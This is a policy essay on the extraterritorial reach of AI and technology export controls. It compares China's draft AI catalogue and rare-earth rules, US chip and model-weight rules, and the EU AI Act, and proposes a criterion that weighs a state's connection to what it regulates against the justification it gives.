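The exclusion for hosted access applies to *restricted* models, so it doesn't clearly protect a company whose model is banned because it was trained on core data. According to UDN's *大陸兩大AI模型 開放海外授權*, the ministry's position is that companies can basically release new open-weight models once they have reported them.

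Companies delivering weights to a foreign customer would face a slower process. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) explains that an exporter of restricted technology needs a letter of intent from local officials before it begins substantive negotiations, and the officials have 30 business days to decide. After signing the contract, the exporter needs a permit, which takes up to 15 more business days.

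China defines the export of hosted models more narrowly than the United States does in practice. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export. That use would not have been an export under MOFCOM's definition, so an official bound by that definition could not have sent the letter.

MOFCOM's proposal on weights closely resembles the control that the United States announced in January 2025. Both use a threshold of 10^26 operations and leave out weights that are already public. But BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreigners trained abroad on advanced chips. MOFCOM's proposal concerns technology leaving China, and Akin reports that it does not cover products made with the listed technologies. China can therefore base its control on territory, as the United States could if its rule covered only weights leaving America.

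China's stated aim deserves the same scrutiny as an American one. MOFCOM said it wanted to ensure "the safety and controllability" of AI, and cited the risk of attacks on infrastructure or government systems. That explains the ban on malicious code, but does much less to explain the inclusion of memory chip designs or the twelve solar technologies in the same announcement. ChinaTalk says the catalogue has become a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries, and that the controls on frontier models and chips mainly protect intellectual property. A state may want to keep its companies' lead, but that is a different aim from preventing cyberattacks.

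### Registration now, a catalogue later

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Until the new catalogue is published, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take over technology in China. MOFCOM can extend this requirement to other situations by notice. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way when it took effect.

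ChinaTalk links the provision on foreign takeovers to Manus, an agent start-up with Chinese roots that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities forced the companies to undo the deal. ChinaTalk concludes that similar deals would now need an export licence and that moving abroad would not free a company from Chinese jurisdiction. But for the moment such deals need only registration, and the provision refers to technology *in China*. A start-up that moves its code from China to Singapore is exporting it, and China has a strong claim to regulate that export. Its claim over whatever the company later invents in Singapore would be much weaker.

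DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this approval in its headline, but the article quotes a post in which the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian says the companies completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing and overseas use. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn against confusing registration with a licence. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax said it had registered some recent and forthcoming models.

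Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. They took a year to complete the December 2023 revision, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). The next one took about six months, from January to July 2025. The "interim" duty could therefore last well into 2027.

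Companies have already acted, before the draft takes effect. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to help with hacking. The draft may not be the only reason. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models would soon be able to do real harm, which is a reason for caution whatever the export law.

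### A German magnet with Chinese metal in it

China's rare-earth rules of October 2025 reached much further abroad. Announcement 61, which MOFCOM issued ten days after BIS published the Affiliates Rule, required people outside China to get MOFCOM's permission before exporting certain goods to other foreign countries.

A German factory that made a €100 magnet and sold it to a carmaker in Poland would need a Chinese licence if the magnet contained ten cents' worth of a listed Chinese rare earth, because the Chinese text of the announcement set the threshold at 0.1% of the product's value. It would also need one if it used Chinese magnet-making technology, even if the magnet contained no Chinese metal. The rule also covered re-exports of listed items that came from China.

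CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* compares the technology provision to the US foreign direct product rule, and the 0.1% threshold to the *de minimis* rule in the EAR. Under the *de minimis* rule, foreign-made goods generally come under US control if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of their value, or 10% for a few embargoed destinations.

The Chinese and American rules differ less than their thresholds do. China's threshold is 250 times lower than the usual American one, but BIS sets no minimum for some goods, including certain chipmaking equipment, and the foreign direct product rule requires no American content. MOFCOM also applied its threshold only to listed magnets, related materials and parts containing them, whereas the American percentages apply to goods of nearly every kind.

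The two governments also used the same 50% ownership threshold. Chinese officials would in principle refuse applications involving buyers on China's control lists or companies at least 50% owned by those buyers. They would also refuse applications for foreign military users, and would decide case by case on applications connected with advanced chips or with AI that has potential military uses.

The objections to the American rules therefore apply to China's as well. A state can plausibly invoke its security to control a magnet meant for a missile that might be fired at it. But if the magnet is meant for a family car, China has no better claim to regulate the German seller than the United States has to regulate a French company selling robot vacuum cleaners. The European Communities argued in 1982 that goods have no nationality, and that argument applies to Chinese metal as much as to American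 compressor designs.

Most of Announcement 61 never took effect. The licence requirement for Chinese-origin items began immediately, but those based on Chinese content and technology were due to start on 1 December (Mayer Brown, 2025), and China suspended the rule before then. The suspension, part of the October 2025 trade deal, was originally due to end on 10 November 2026 (Japan External Trade Organization, 2026). The day before, MOFCOM extended it to 10 January 2027 without giving further details, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and other materials going to the United States lasts until 27 January.

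The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule also ends on 10 January. If bargaining over a control casts doubt on the claim that security required it, that doubt applies equally to the Affiliates Rule and China's Announcement 61. Both governments can reply that a state may give up some security to gain more.

China has meanwhile kept using the legal power behind the rule. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) traces that power to Article 49 of the country's 2024 regulations on dual-use items, which lets MOFCOM require licences for transfers between foreigners. In April 2026, MOFCOM (2026) put seven EU organisations on a restricted list, including the Belgian arms manufacturer FN Herstal. It barred both exporters in China and people overseas from supplying them with Chinese dual-use items. Like a US Entity List entry, the listing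 named particular companies and bound third parties abroad.

### Entering a market and leaving one

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates what AI foreigners may supply to Europe, but it does not stop anyone from supplying AI to foreigners. It is the EU's main example of a general AI framework with public-interest aims. Article 1 lists health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment, along with innovation and a working internal market.

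The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established (Article 2). It also applies to foreign providers and users of AI systems if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". That covers a company in India that uses AI to score loan applications for a Portuguese bank. The drafters said they wanted to prevent "circumvention", and BIS later had a similar aim with remote compute.

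A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. According to the recitals, this policy should apply wherever the training took place. If training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese thresholds, the Act presumes the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or order it to withdraw the model from the EU market.

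American objections to the EU's AI Act have mostly concerned its burden. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. That July, Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that helps developers comply with the Act, arguing that the code went beyond the law. These complaints may be right, but they are about whether the rules are wise, and they would apply equally to an American statute with the same duties.

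Another complaint is that European digital rules single out foreigners. In *The Mirage of Territoriality*, Blažo (2025) considers this charge against the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. Blažo notes that all the designated platforms have parent companies outside the EU, but denies that this makes the law primarily extraterritorial, since it covers services offered to users in the Union. The same answer works for the AI Act, because European developers of comparable models have the same duties.

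The output rule is harder to defend in its widest form. Suppose a clinic in São Paulo uses AI to write a report for a Brazilian patient, who later shows it to a doctor in Lisbon. Read literally, Article 2 would cover the clinic because the output was used in the Union. The recitals refer to output *intended* for use there, which would exclude the clinic. The narrower reading is better, because otherwise the EU could gain jurisdiction over a Brazilian clinic through a patient's later decision to travel.

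Market-entry conditions and export bans differ in whom they protect and whom they deprive. The EU restricts AI to protect people in Europe, who can vote against the politicians responsible. A developer that finds the conditions too burdensome can still sell everywhere else. An export ban takes the product away from people abroad, who had no say in the decision and may be unable to meet its conditions. For example, a hospital in Lisbon had no way to qualify for Fable in June 2026.

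The developer's freedom to leave has limits. Blažo accepts the legal scholar Anu Bradford's argument that the EU market is too large for most companies to abandon, so they often follow its rules elsewhere too. Blažo also distinguishes between conduct that a company can divide between markets and conduct it can't. A provider can block a hosted model in Europe and leave it running in Japan, but it can't train the same model on different data for each market, so a European rule on training may shape a model that people use in Japan.

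The EU's basis for jurisdiction would be just as strong if China used it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already let officials order technical measures against foreign services that reach the Chinese public and break Chinese law. They also require content to uphold "core socialist values". Anyone who accepts that the EU may set conditions for its own market has to accept that China may do so too, but can still object to the content requirement as censorship.

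### What governments say about each other's rules

MOFCOM accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls" when it added more Chinese companies to its Entity List in September 2025. Less than a month later, the ministry issued the rare-earth rules and called them "a legitimate action" in a bilingual statement. SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025) reproduces an answer in which the ministry said that controlling such dual-use items was "an internationally common practice". Controls on exports from a country's own territory are common, but far fewer countries claim the right to control foreign-made goods because they contain a trace of domestic content, and the best-known of these is the United States.

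The United States had been claiming control over foreign-made goods for decades when President Trump complained on 10 October 2025 that China was claiming control over goods it had not made. He called this "absolutely unheard of in International Trade".

European legislators have been somewhat more consistent. They objected in 1996 to US laws that punished a French company for investing in Iran, and the AI Act does not regulate what a foreign company sells to Iran. But any regulator can cite "circumvention" as a reason to extend a rule abroad, and the EU can less easily reject that reason from Washington after using it itself.

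In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, China describes the AI catalogue as routine and says it targets no country. Yuyuan Tantian contrasted this with American export bans and "blockades". The draft names no country, while American chip rules name several, so the contrast is fair for the draft. But China's April list includes seven European organisations, so the contrast doesn't fairly describe Chinese practice as a whole.

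One Chinese complaint does hold up when the roles are reversed. When American officials threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies for distilling American models, MOFCOM accused the United States of sanctioning Chinese companies on "fabricated grounds". China's draft also protects national AI know-how, but it does so by regulating exporters in China, not by punishing American companies for learning from a Chinese model's answers.

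### Can a copy be justified by reciprocity?

A defender of Announcement 61 could say that China only did to others what the United States had done to it. That is a strong reply to Washington, because American officials who defend the foreign direct product rule can hardly call a Chinese version unlawful.

China cannot use the American rule to justify restricting the German magnet maker. International law allows countermeasures, in which a wronged state temporarily stops honouring its own obligations towards the wrongdoer. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility require countermeasures to be proportionate and aimed at making the wrongdoer comply. The state may suspend only obligations it owes to the wrongdoer. Germany did not write the American rule, so that rule does not change what China owes Germany.

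The defence also requires China to say whether American control over foreign-made goods is lawful. If it is, China needs no excuse for copying it, but if it is not, the copy is also unlawful unless China confines it to the United States. Decree 835 cites reciprocity as a basis for jurisdiction, but that does not solve the problem, because a Chinese regulation cannot reduce China's obligations to other countries.

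Some Chinese measures fit the model of a countermeasure better. In August 2026 MOFCOM presented a set of measures as a response to restrictions by two US agencies. In June, MOFCOM (2026) said it had restricted exports to ten US organisations partly to protect national security and prevent proliferation, and partly because Washington had listed Chinese firms as military companies. Both reasons may be sincere. But if the ministry would lift these restrictions as soon as Washington changed its list, the danger from the organisations' purchases can't have been its main reason.

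Copying American controls may be effective even where it is unjustified. China suspended its October rules and the United States its September rules in the same deal, and the threat to magnet supplies probably gave China more bargaining power than another protest would have. But copying weakens China's legal position, because the case against control by origin has rested partly on how few states practise it. American lawyers can cite each new MOFCOM rule that requires foreigners to get a licence for foreign-made goods as a further example of the practice.

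## What criterion would work better?

Under the sanctions-framework distinction, the American rule on remote compute, China's rare-earth rules and the EU's AI Act are all legitimate, because each is a published rule with a stated public-interest aim. Diplomats already defend two simpler tests. One lets the state that imposes the control decide whether it is legitimate, and the other treats economic coercion as illegitimate unless the United Nations has authorised it.

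### Leaving the judgement to the state

In a paper on WTO reform, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2025) argues that no outsider can say what a state's security requires, because such judgements are "subjective assessments" that each government makes "on behalf of its society". The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) then asked other members to adopt an official interpretation of the security exceptions. Under that interpretation, a panel could only "note the invocation" when a state relied on an exception, according to *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026).

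The case for this view is strong. If a government underestimates a threat, its own people suffer, and trade judges in Geneva do not answer to them. Judges also rarely see the intelligence behind a control, and USTR doubts that 166 governments with very different values could safely discuss it. The 2026 paper adds that litigation is futile, because no government will drop a measure that it considers necessary for its security. The United States itself kept its steel tariffs after losing a case over them in 2022.

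The Biden administration proposed a gentler version in December 2024. A state would keep its security measure, but a country that lost trade could bring a "non-violation" claim, which seeks compensation without a finding that anyone broke the rules. Thailand, for example, could not force the United States to license chips, but it might win the right to withdraw trade benefits of similar value. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog asks whether the Trump administration still supports this route.

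This view establishes who has the final say over a control but doesn't show that the control is justified. Applied evenly, it would require the United States to accept China's claim over a German factory's magnets whenever China cited security. The phrase "on behalf of its society" also supports less than the United States wants. The US government may decide what risks Americans should run, but a Malaysian data centre belongs to another society, whose government has the same right.

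Some of the judgement is objective. USTR says that states may not simply declare themselves developing countries, because people can measure development. People can also measure whether weaker models find the same software flaws as Fable, as Anthropic did.

### Requiring UN authority

In June 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 116 to 51, with six abstentions, to make 4 December an International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures. The UN uses "unilateral coercive measures" to mean economic pressure, mainly sanctions, that states apply without the Security Council's authority. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures* (2025), speakers for the large blocs of developing countries said these measures cut people off from food, medicines and technology. Malaysia, speaking for South-East Asian states, objected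 that governments often impose them without consulting anyone. China's delegate complained that they put one country's laws above international law.

China repeated the demand in October 2026 on behalf of 28 countries, including Russia, Egypt and Iran. Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026) reports that they want Western states to lift all unilateral coercive measures immediately and unconditionally.

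The best argument for this position is that a state acting alone is accuser, judge and enforcer at once. The UN Charter authorizes the Security Council to order economic measures on behalf of all members. Without that authority, only states with large markets or scarce technology can coerce others. The United States, for example, can cut Malaysia off from advanced chips, and Malaysia has nothing comparable to withhold.

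The EU's members, Britain and Canada voted against the 2025 resolution. The European Union's *Explanation of vote* (2025) called the resolution's blanket condemnation of sanctions "legally incorrect" and complained that some of its sponsors impose opaque sanctions themselves. The EU has the stronger legal argument, since states have a general right to decide what leaves their territory. General Assembly resolutions are also not binding, and the votes reflect pressure as well as principle. In October 2026 the annual resolution against the US embargo on Cuba passed by 130 to 17, with 25 abstentions, after more than 160 countries had supported it the year before. AP's *UN condemns US economic embargo of Cuba though more nations sit out* links the drop to American lobbying. Support fell even though the embargo had become no more lawful and the United States had increased its pressure on Cuba.

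A test based on UN authority would also rule out almost every export control. The United States and China can both veto Security Council decisions, so neither could ever get approval for a control aimed at the other. China's own listing of seven European organisations in April 2026 would fail the test. A supporter of the test can reply that ordinary export controls are not coercive, because they keep dangerous goods from people who might misuse them and do not try to change a government's policy. That is a fair reply, but it makes a control's legitimacy depend on its aim rather than on UN authority.

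### What generality is worth

The philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known account of why laws should be general. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined an inept king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists them: Rex decides every case ad hoc, keeps his rules secret, applies them to past conduct, writes them unclearly, contradicts himself, demands the impossible, changes the rules constantly and ignores them when he governs.

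The sanctions-framework distinction tests only for the first of these failures, or the first two if "published" is part of the test. Published AI controls have had several of the others. BIS's new reading of what it means to supply chips "for" a Chinese company applies to sales that suppliers made years ago. China's draft catalogue restricts models in the world's top ten but does not specify which ranking counts. The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for eighteen months while officials promised not to enforce it.

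General rules are still valuable because people can plan around rules they know in advance. John Locke contrasted standing laws with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees", under which people never know what they can rely on. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) notes that ancient writers thought some cases too difficult for general rules, though they wanted to keep such cases to a minimum. A newly discovered flaw in a released AI model might well be such a case.

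A rule written in general terms can also single out one target. Suppose a government bans chip sales to any developer with fewer than 300 employees and a model of more than 600 billion parameters, knowing that only one company in the world matches. The ban has the same effect as one that names the company. Gowder (2016) argues in *The rule of law* that a rule is general only if officials can justify the distinctions it draws by public reasons to everyone concerned. The government would therefore have to explain why a developer with 299 employees is more dangerous than one with 301.

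A rule that singles out one country may meet the same standard. If companies there must give the country's army computing power on request, that is a public reason for treating them differently. The reasons for a rule's distinctions therefore matter more than its wording.

Some of Fuller's successors add procedure to the list. Waldron argues that people need a chance to put their case and examine the evidence against them. Gowder expects officials to explain how a rule applies to someone and to hear that person's arguments.

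It is less clear whether a state owes any of this to foreigners. Gowder says that law's protections belong to the people whom a state claims authority to command, but leaves open the case of foreigners outside its territory. That definition suggests an answer for AI controls. The United States claims authority to command a data-centre operator in Johor, so it should explain itself to that operator and listen to the reply. It never claimed to command the Portuguese hospital that could no longer use Fable, although the hospital may have lost as much. A state that issues commands abroad therefore takes on duties towards more people than one that only regulates its own companies.

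### What a public-interest aim is worth

Cedric Ryngaert, the Utrecht law professor who warned that the Restatement's domestic version of reasonableness favours US interests, has also written the fullest defence of states that regulate abroad for the common good. Ryngaert starts from global public goods, such as a stable climate, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped provide them. States are tempted to leave the work to others, and a treaty needs the consent of the same states that are failing to contribute. In the inaugural lecture *Unilateral Jurisdiction and Global Values* (2014), Ryngaert suggests that one state can overcome this problem by applying its own rules to people in countries with lax ones.

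Ryngaert (2021), in *Ryngaert's Selfless Intervention*, concludes that a rule may need only a weak territorial link if it serves an interest that states widely recognise, preferably in a treaty. One example is a trade restriction that supports the goals of the Paris climate agreement. American secondary sanctions, by contrast, often lack both a real link with the United States and international agreement that the target is doing wrong, so Ryngaert thinks they may well violate the law of jurisdiction.

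This argument supports some AI controls much more than others. People everywhere gain if an AI model cannot help terrorists make a pathogen, and in resolution 1540 of 2004 the Security Council ordered all states to control exports that could give such groups nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Ryngaert's argument could support a control designed for that danger even if the control's link with the regulating state was weak. Keeping China's army behind America's is different, because one country gains relative strength only if the other loses it. That aim may be a good reason for a US export control, but it is a national interest, so it can't make up for a weak link in the same way.

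Ryngaert accepts that states usually regulate abroad when it also serves their own interests, often because strict rules at home would otherwise put their own companies at a disadvantage. A state may also push most of the burden onto foreigners while claiming to act for humanity. Critics conclude that such claims disguise domination. Ryngaert replies that power also shapes multilateral talks, and that someone has to act first.

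Ryngaert's proposed restraints are more useful than this reply. A state that regulates abroad should give the foreigners it affects a say, accept foreign rules that work as well as its own, and compensate people who lose out. Some connection with the regulating state must remain, however good the cause. In the shrimp case, the WTO's judges imposed something close to the first two restraints when they expected the United States to hear the excluded countries and accept other effective ways of protecting turtles.

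### What agreement between states is worth

States that distrust each other's aims could choose to accept only the controls they have agreed on. The main body for reaching such agreements is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the 17 members of CoCom, the Arrangement's Cold War predecessor, began negotiating the new body's structure in November 1993 and reached agreement in December 1995. Molnár (2026) counts 33 founding states in *General Debate Statement*, and the Arrangement's own list shows 42 members today.

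Wassenaar is not a treaty. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes it and similar groups as informal bodies that work by consensus, although many non-members use their lists as a model. Even with an agreed list, each government decides which sales to license, so two members can treat the same Chinese buyer differently.

The other members cannot easily end Russia's vetoes by expelling it, because the Arrangement has no procedure for doing so and Russia would not vote for its own removal. According to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), Russia stays partly to block proposals that might harm it. Governments have responded by acting outside the group. In September 2025 the European Commission added advanced computing circuits, quantum technology and chipmaking equipment to the EU's control list, all of which Russia had blocked (WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export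 control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025)).

Even without Russia's veto, a Wassenaar decision would be little evidence of whether the affected countries accept a control on AI chips. It would show that 41 sellers agree, but China, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are not members.

Agreement is still good evidence that a danger is real, especially when some of the states that agree would lose business or have no quarrel with the target. The EU's decision to list the items that Russia blocked is better evidence about advanced chips than any American statement, though the same decision by a government that does not depend on US protection would be better still. Requiring agreement would be a mistake, because a country that is itself the danger could then refuse.

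### A criterion in two parts

The criterion below combines these ideas because each supplies something the others lack. No court or government applies it as a whole. The first step is to assess how closely the state is connected to the conduct it regulates, and the second is to assess how well the state can justify the control. The further the control reaches, the more justification it needs.

A connection is *close* when a state regulates people, companies and goods in its territory, its own companies abroad, or foreign products as they enter its market. It is *partial* when the state regulates goods of its own origin after they have left, or makes its exporters impose conditions on foreign buyers. It is *thin* when the state regulates foreigners because of the technology, machinery or trace of material that went into an item, or because of a service they perform with it. If two foreigners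 do business with none of these links to a state, it should not regulate them unless they directly threaten its security, as a forger of its currency does.

Many controls combine these connections, so each duty has to be tested separately. The same regulation may rest on a strong connection to the United States when it binds an American exporter, but a weak one when it binds a Malaysian operator.

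The table shows how the demands rise between the two ends of the scale. A partial connection calls for something in between.

| What the state must show | If the connection is close | If the connection is thin |
|---|---|---|
| A risk tied to the item or user | A plausible account of how someone could cause harm | Evidence about this kind of item in the hands of this kind of user |
| Tailoring | It may catch some harmless uses while officials work out a narrower rule | It exempts ordinary uses from the start |
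| Like treatment of like cases | Officials can explain the exceptions they make | They also accept foreign safeguards that work as well |
| Published reasons and review | Those under orders get reasons and can go to court; an emergency order expires unless officials renew it with reasons | Foreigners can also contest the control before someone who did not write it |
| No trading for unrelated gains | A bargain weakens the claim that security was the reason | A bargain may leave the state with no basis for regulating at all |

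The last row shows most clearly why distance matters. When the United States refuses to let chips leave California, it can rely on territorial jurisdiction even if its security argument is poor. When it regulates a Malaysian company's dealings with a Chinese one, its claim to jurisdiction rests almost entirely on the security argument. If officials then drop the control in return for soybean purchases, they undermine that claim.

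Overreach also gets more dangerous as more states copy it. *The Increasing Extraterritoriality of EU Sanctions Law* (Göcke, 2026) shows that the EU used to base its sanctions strictly on territory and nationality, but now increasingly applies its measures against Russia to dealings with no genuine link to the EU. Göcke warns that if other regions do the same, companies will face so many conflicting orders that they may have to operate in only one part of the world.

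Not every bargain counts as a trade for unrelated gains. Anthropic got its models back after promising to look for security risks, a promise that bears directly on the danger officials had cited. A government may also give up one protection for another that matters more, provided it says so. But since January 2026, the United States has allowed some advanced chips to go to China on conditions that include independent testing and, as Völkerrechtsblog reports, a 25% tariff on chips made abroad. Testing may reveal something about a chip, but the tariff raises money without making the chips any less useful to an army.

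The criterion does not test whether a measure is lawful under domestic law. The June order might have met every part of it and still have exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. A measure that fails the criterion is usually unjustified but compatible with international law if the state has a close connection to what it regulates. If the connection is thin, the measure probably also violates international law, because the protective principle requires a real threat.

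### Six measures

The measures of 2025 and 2026 often meet the criterion in one part and fail it in another. The table shows the results for each measure as written, including the two that never took full effect and the Chinese catalogue, which is still a draft.

| Measure | Connection | Justification | Verdict | Sanctions-framework distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Close | Real concern about hacking, but no published evidence or expiry date, and a ban on every foreigner and every use | Justified for a few days, not for eighteen | None |
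| Diffusion Rule's control on weights | Close for weights leaving the United States, thin for weights trained abroad | Treats computing used in training as a sign of danger, whoever receives the weights | Arguable for exports, unjustified between two foreign companies | Legitimate |
| US remote compute rule, November 2026 | Close for American exporters, thin for foreign operators | Names a kind of user and a size limit, but gives no specific reason for listing Brazil and offers foreigners no independent review | Justified for large American sales that serve Chinese companies, doubtful for foreign operators, unexplained for Brazil | Legitimate |
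| China's AI catalogue | Close | Strong on malicious code, weak on models that merely rank highly | Justified for the first, unjustified for the second | Legitimate |
| China's rare-earth rules | Close for exports from China, thin for foreign goods with Chinese content or technology | Cover magnets for family cars as well as for missiles | Arguable for weapons, unjustified for ordinary foreign goods | Legitimate |
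| EU AI Act | Close for products entering the market, thin for output that reaches Europe by chance | Duties rise with risk and apply to European developers too | Justified, if the output rule covers only output intended for Europe | Legitimate |

The distinction and the criterion differ most on the rare-earth rules. Under the distinction, the rules are legitimate because MOFCOM published conditions for everyone and cited security. But applying them to a German magnet bound for a Polish car factory fails the criterion, because a trace of Chinese metal is a weak connection to China and the magnet poses no threat to anyone. The American claim over two Chinese companies exchanging a file fails for similar reasons.

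The two tests also differ on the June order, which the distinction cannot classify. Under the criterion, a government may stop its own company immediately and is then judged on how it used the time gained. After a week, the Commerce Department had neither published its evidence nor narrowed the ban.

A firmer verdict on the remote compute rule would depend on how BIS uses it. The duties on foreign operators will be easier to defend if BIS grants licences for ordinary commercial computing and publishes its reasons for refusing other applications. If Malaysia screens the same customers effectively under its own law, BIS should accept that screening and not impose its own duties on Malaysian operators.

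Some sanctions that would fail under the distinction could pass under the criterion. Britain's delegate told the General Assembly in 2025 that British sanctions bind only British persons and dealings with the British economy, and that Britain's public list gives reasons for each name. Suppose Britain froze the London bank account of a foreign company that had supplied guidance chips for missiles, to make the company stop. The freeze would fail under the distinction because it would be a unilateral, ad hoc measure meant to change someone's behaviour. It could pass under the criterion because the account is in London and the reason for the freeze concerns what this company did.

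### Secret evidence and urgent danger

A government may be unable to publish the best evidence for a control without exposing a spy or teaching attackers how to exploit a flaw. But it can usually say what kind of harm it fears and which users worry it, and it can let a judge see the rest. In the second *Kadi* case in 2013, which concerned a Saudi businessman on a UN terrorism list, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that authorities may withhold evidence from the person they sanction. But it insisted that judges must be able to see the evidence and decide whether at least one of the stated reasons holds up. Secrecy was even less necessary in Anthropic's case, because the company already knew more about its model than the government did.

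This answer does not fully work across borders. A Chinese or Malaysian company has little reason to trust an American judge who has read American intelligence in private, and there is no international court that both governments trust. When a control on foreigners depends mainly on secret evidence, outsiders can't check whether it is justified, so the criterion counts against it even if the evidence is good. A government whose control is justified may therefore have to accept some distrust if it keeps its evidence secret.

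Urgency is easier to accommodate. Officials who learn that a model can help attackers break into hospitals should not have to spend months writing a rule before they act. They can send a private order, provided it lapses after a week or two unless they renew it with reasons. Renewal could become routine. BIS has twice suspended the Affiliates Rule without giving a substantive reason, and officials could extend an emergency order just as easily. Each renewal should therefore require more than the last, and by the second or third, officials should have to publish evidence and narrow the order's scope. A legislature could make these requirements binding by providing that an order ends automatically if officials miss a step.

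### Weights that nobody can recall

Expiry dates suit hosted access, because a provider can switch a model off again if officials turn out to have been right. They suit weights much less well. If an order against publishing a model's weights lapses and the developer posts them, a later, better-reasoned order can't undo the release. Mistakenly keeping the first order in place would only have delayed the developer.

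The criterion should therefore allow a longer first pause for weights than for hosted access. A sensible rule would keep the weights private until an independent reviewer had examined the evidence, and would give the reviewer a deadline so that officials could not block a release by delaying. To impose the pause, a government should need some evidence about the model itself, such as a test in which it helped people plan an attack. Otherwise, a government could forbid the release of any model forever, because nobody can prove that a model's weights will never do harm.

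American officials may worry just as much about weights in Hangzhou as about weights in San Francisco, but the fact that nobody can delete every copy of a Chinese company's model does not connect it more closely to the United States. If such a model posed a grave and specific threat, the protective principle might support a control on its transfer, but the size of its training run would not be enough to prove one. In practice, Washington could do very little about a developer in China that refused to cooperate.

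### Disagreement about what matters

Two reasonable officials could apply all of this and reach different conclusions. An American who thinks war over Taiwan is likely may accept serious harm to Malaysian data centres to slow China's army down, while a Malaysian may not. Ryngaert concedes in *Unilateral Jurisdiction and Global Values* that no theory of public goods can avoid the moral choices of which goods to prioritise and who should bear the burden of providing them. Similarly, Völkerrechtsblog argues that even published criteria for access to chips would still sort countries into the trusted and the restricted.

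Both objections are correct. The criterion does not determine how many Malaysian jobs a small reduction in the risk of war is worth, and governments that disagree about this will keep disagreeing about the remote compute rule. It can still settle questions that do not depend on that trade-off. Someone who thinks the Chinese army is the gravest danger in the world can agree that BIS owes Brazil a reason, or that a chip rented to the same customer is as dangerous in Virginia as in Singapore. When the benefits and harms are closely balanced and a state has only a weak connection to what it wants to regulate, it should not regulate, because the people who would bear the burden had no part in choosing its government.

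### Drafting around the criterion

A government that knew this test would draft its controls to pass it. Its lawyers could add a page of reasons to every order, set up a review panel that never disagrees, and choose a technical threshold that catches only one foreign company. Fuller's last requirement, that officials administer a rule as they announced it, is the best protection against this. If every company above the threshold needs a licence but officials refuse only the Chinese applicants, the refusals show more about the control than its preamble does, as does officials' failure to restrict a similar domestic product.

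A state can also get around the criterion by giving its orders to domestic companies. According to Göcke, EU sanctions on Russia increasingly require European companies to demand compliance from their business partners and subsidiaries abroad. Such a rule formally regulates a company in Munich, which is a close connection, but the EU is using that company to control what a buyer in Kazakhstan does with the goods. Conditions of this kind therefore count as a partial connection here. Ordering a company to stop selling is different because it changes only that company's conduct, however much its customers lose.

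Trading export controls for unrelated concessions is the hardest part to police. Two presidents can agree in private that a chip control will lapse and that an unrelated purchase will follow a month later, and outsiders may never connect the two. Regular disclosure of who received licences and exemptions would help, since a pattern might emerge over several years. A patient government could still make many such trades before then, and the companies it shut out in the meantime would have no remedy.
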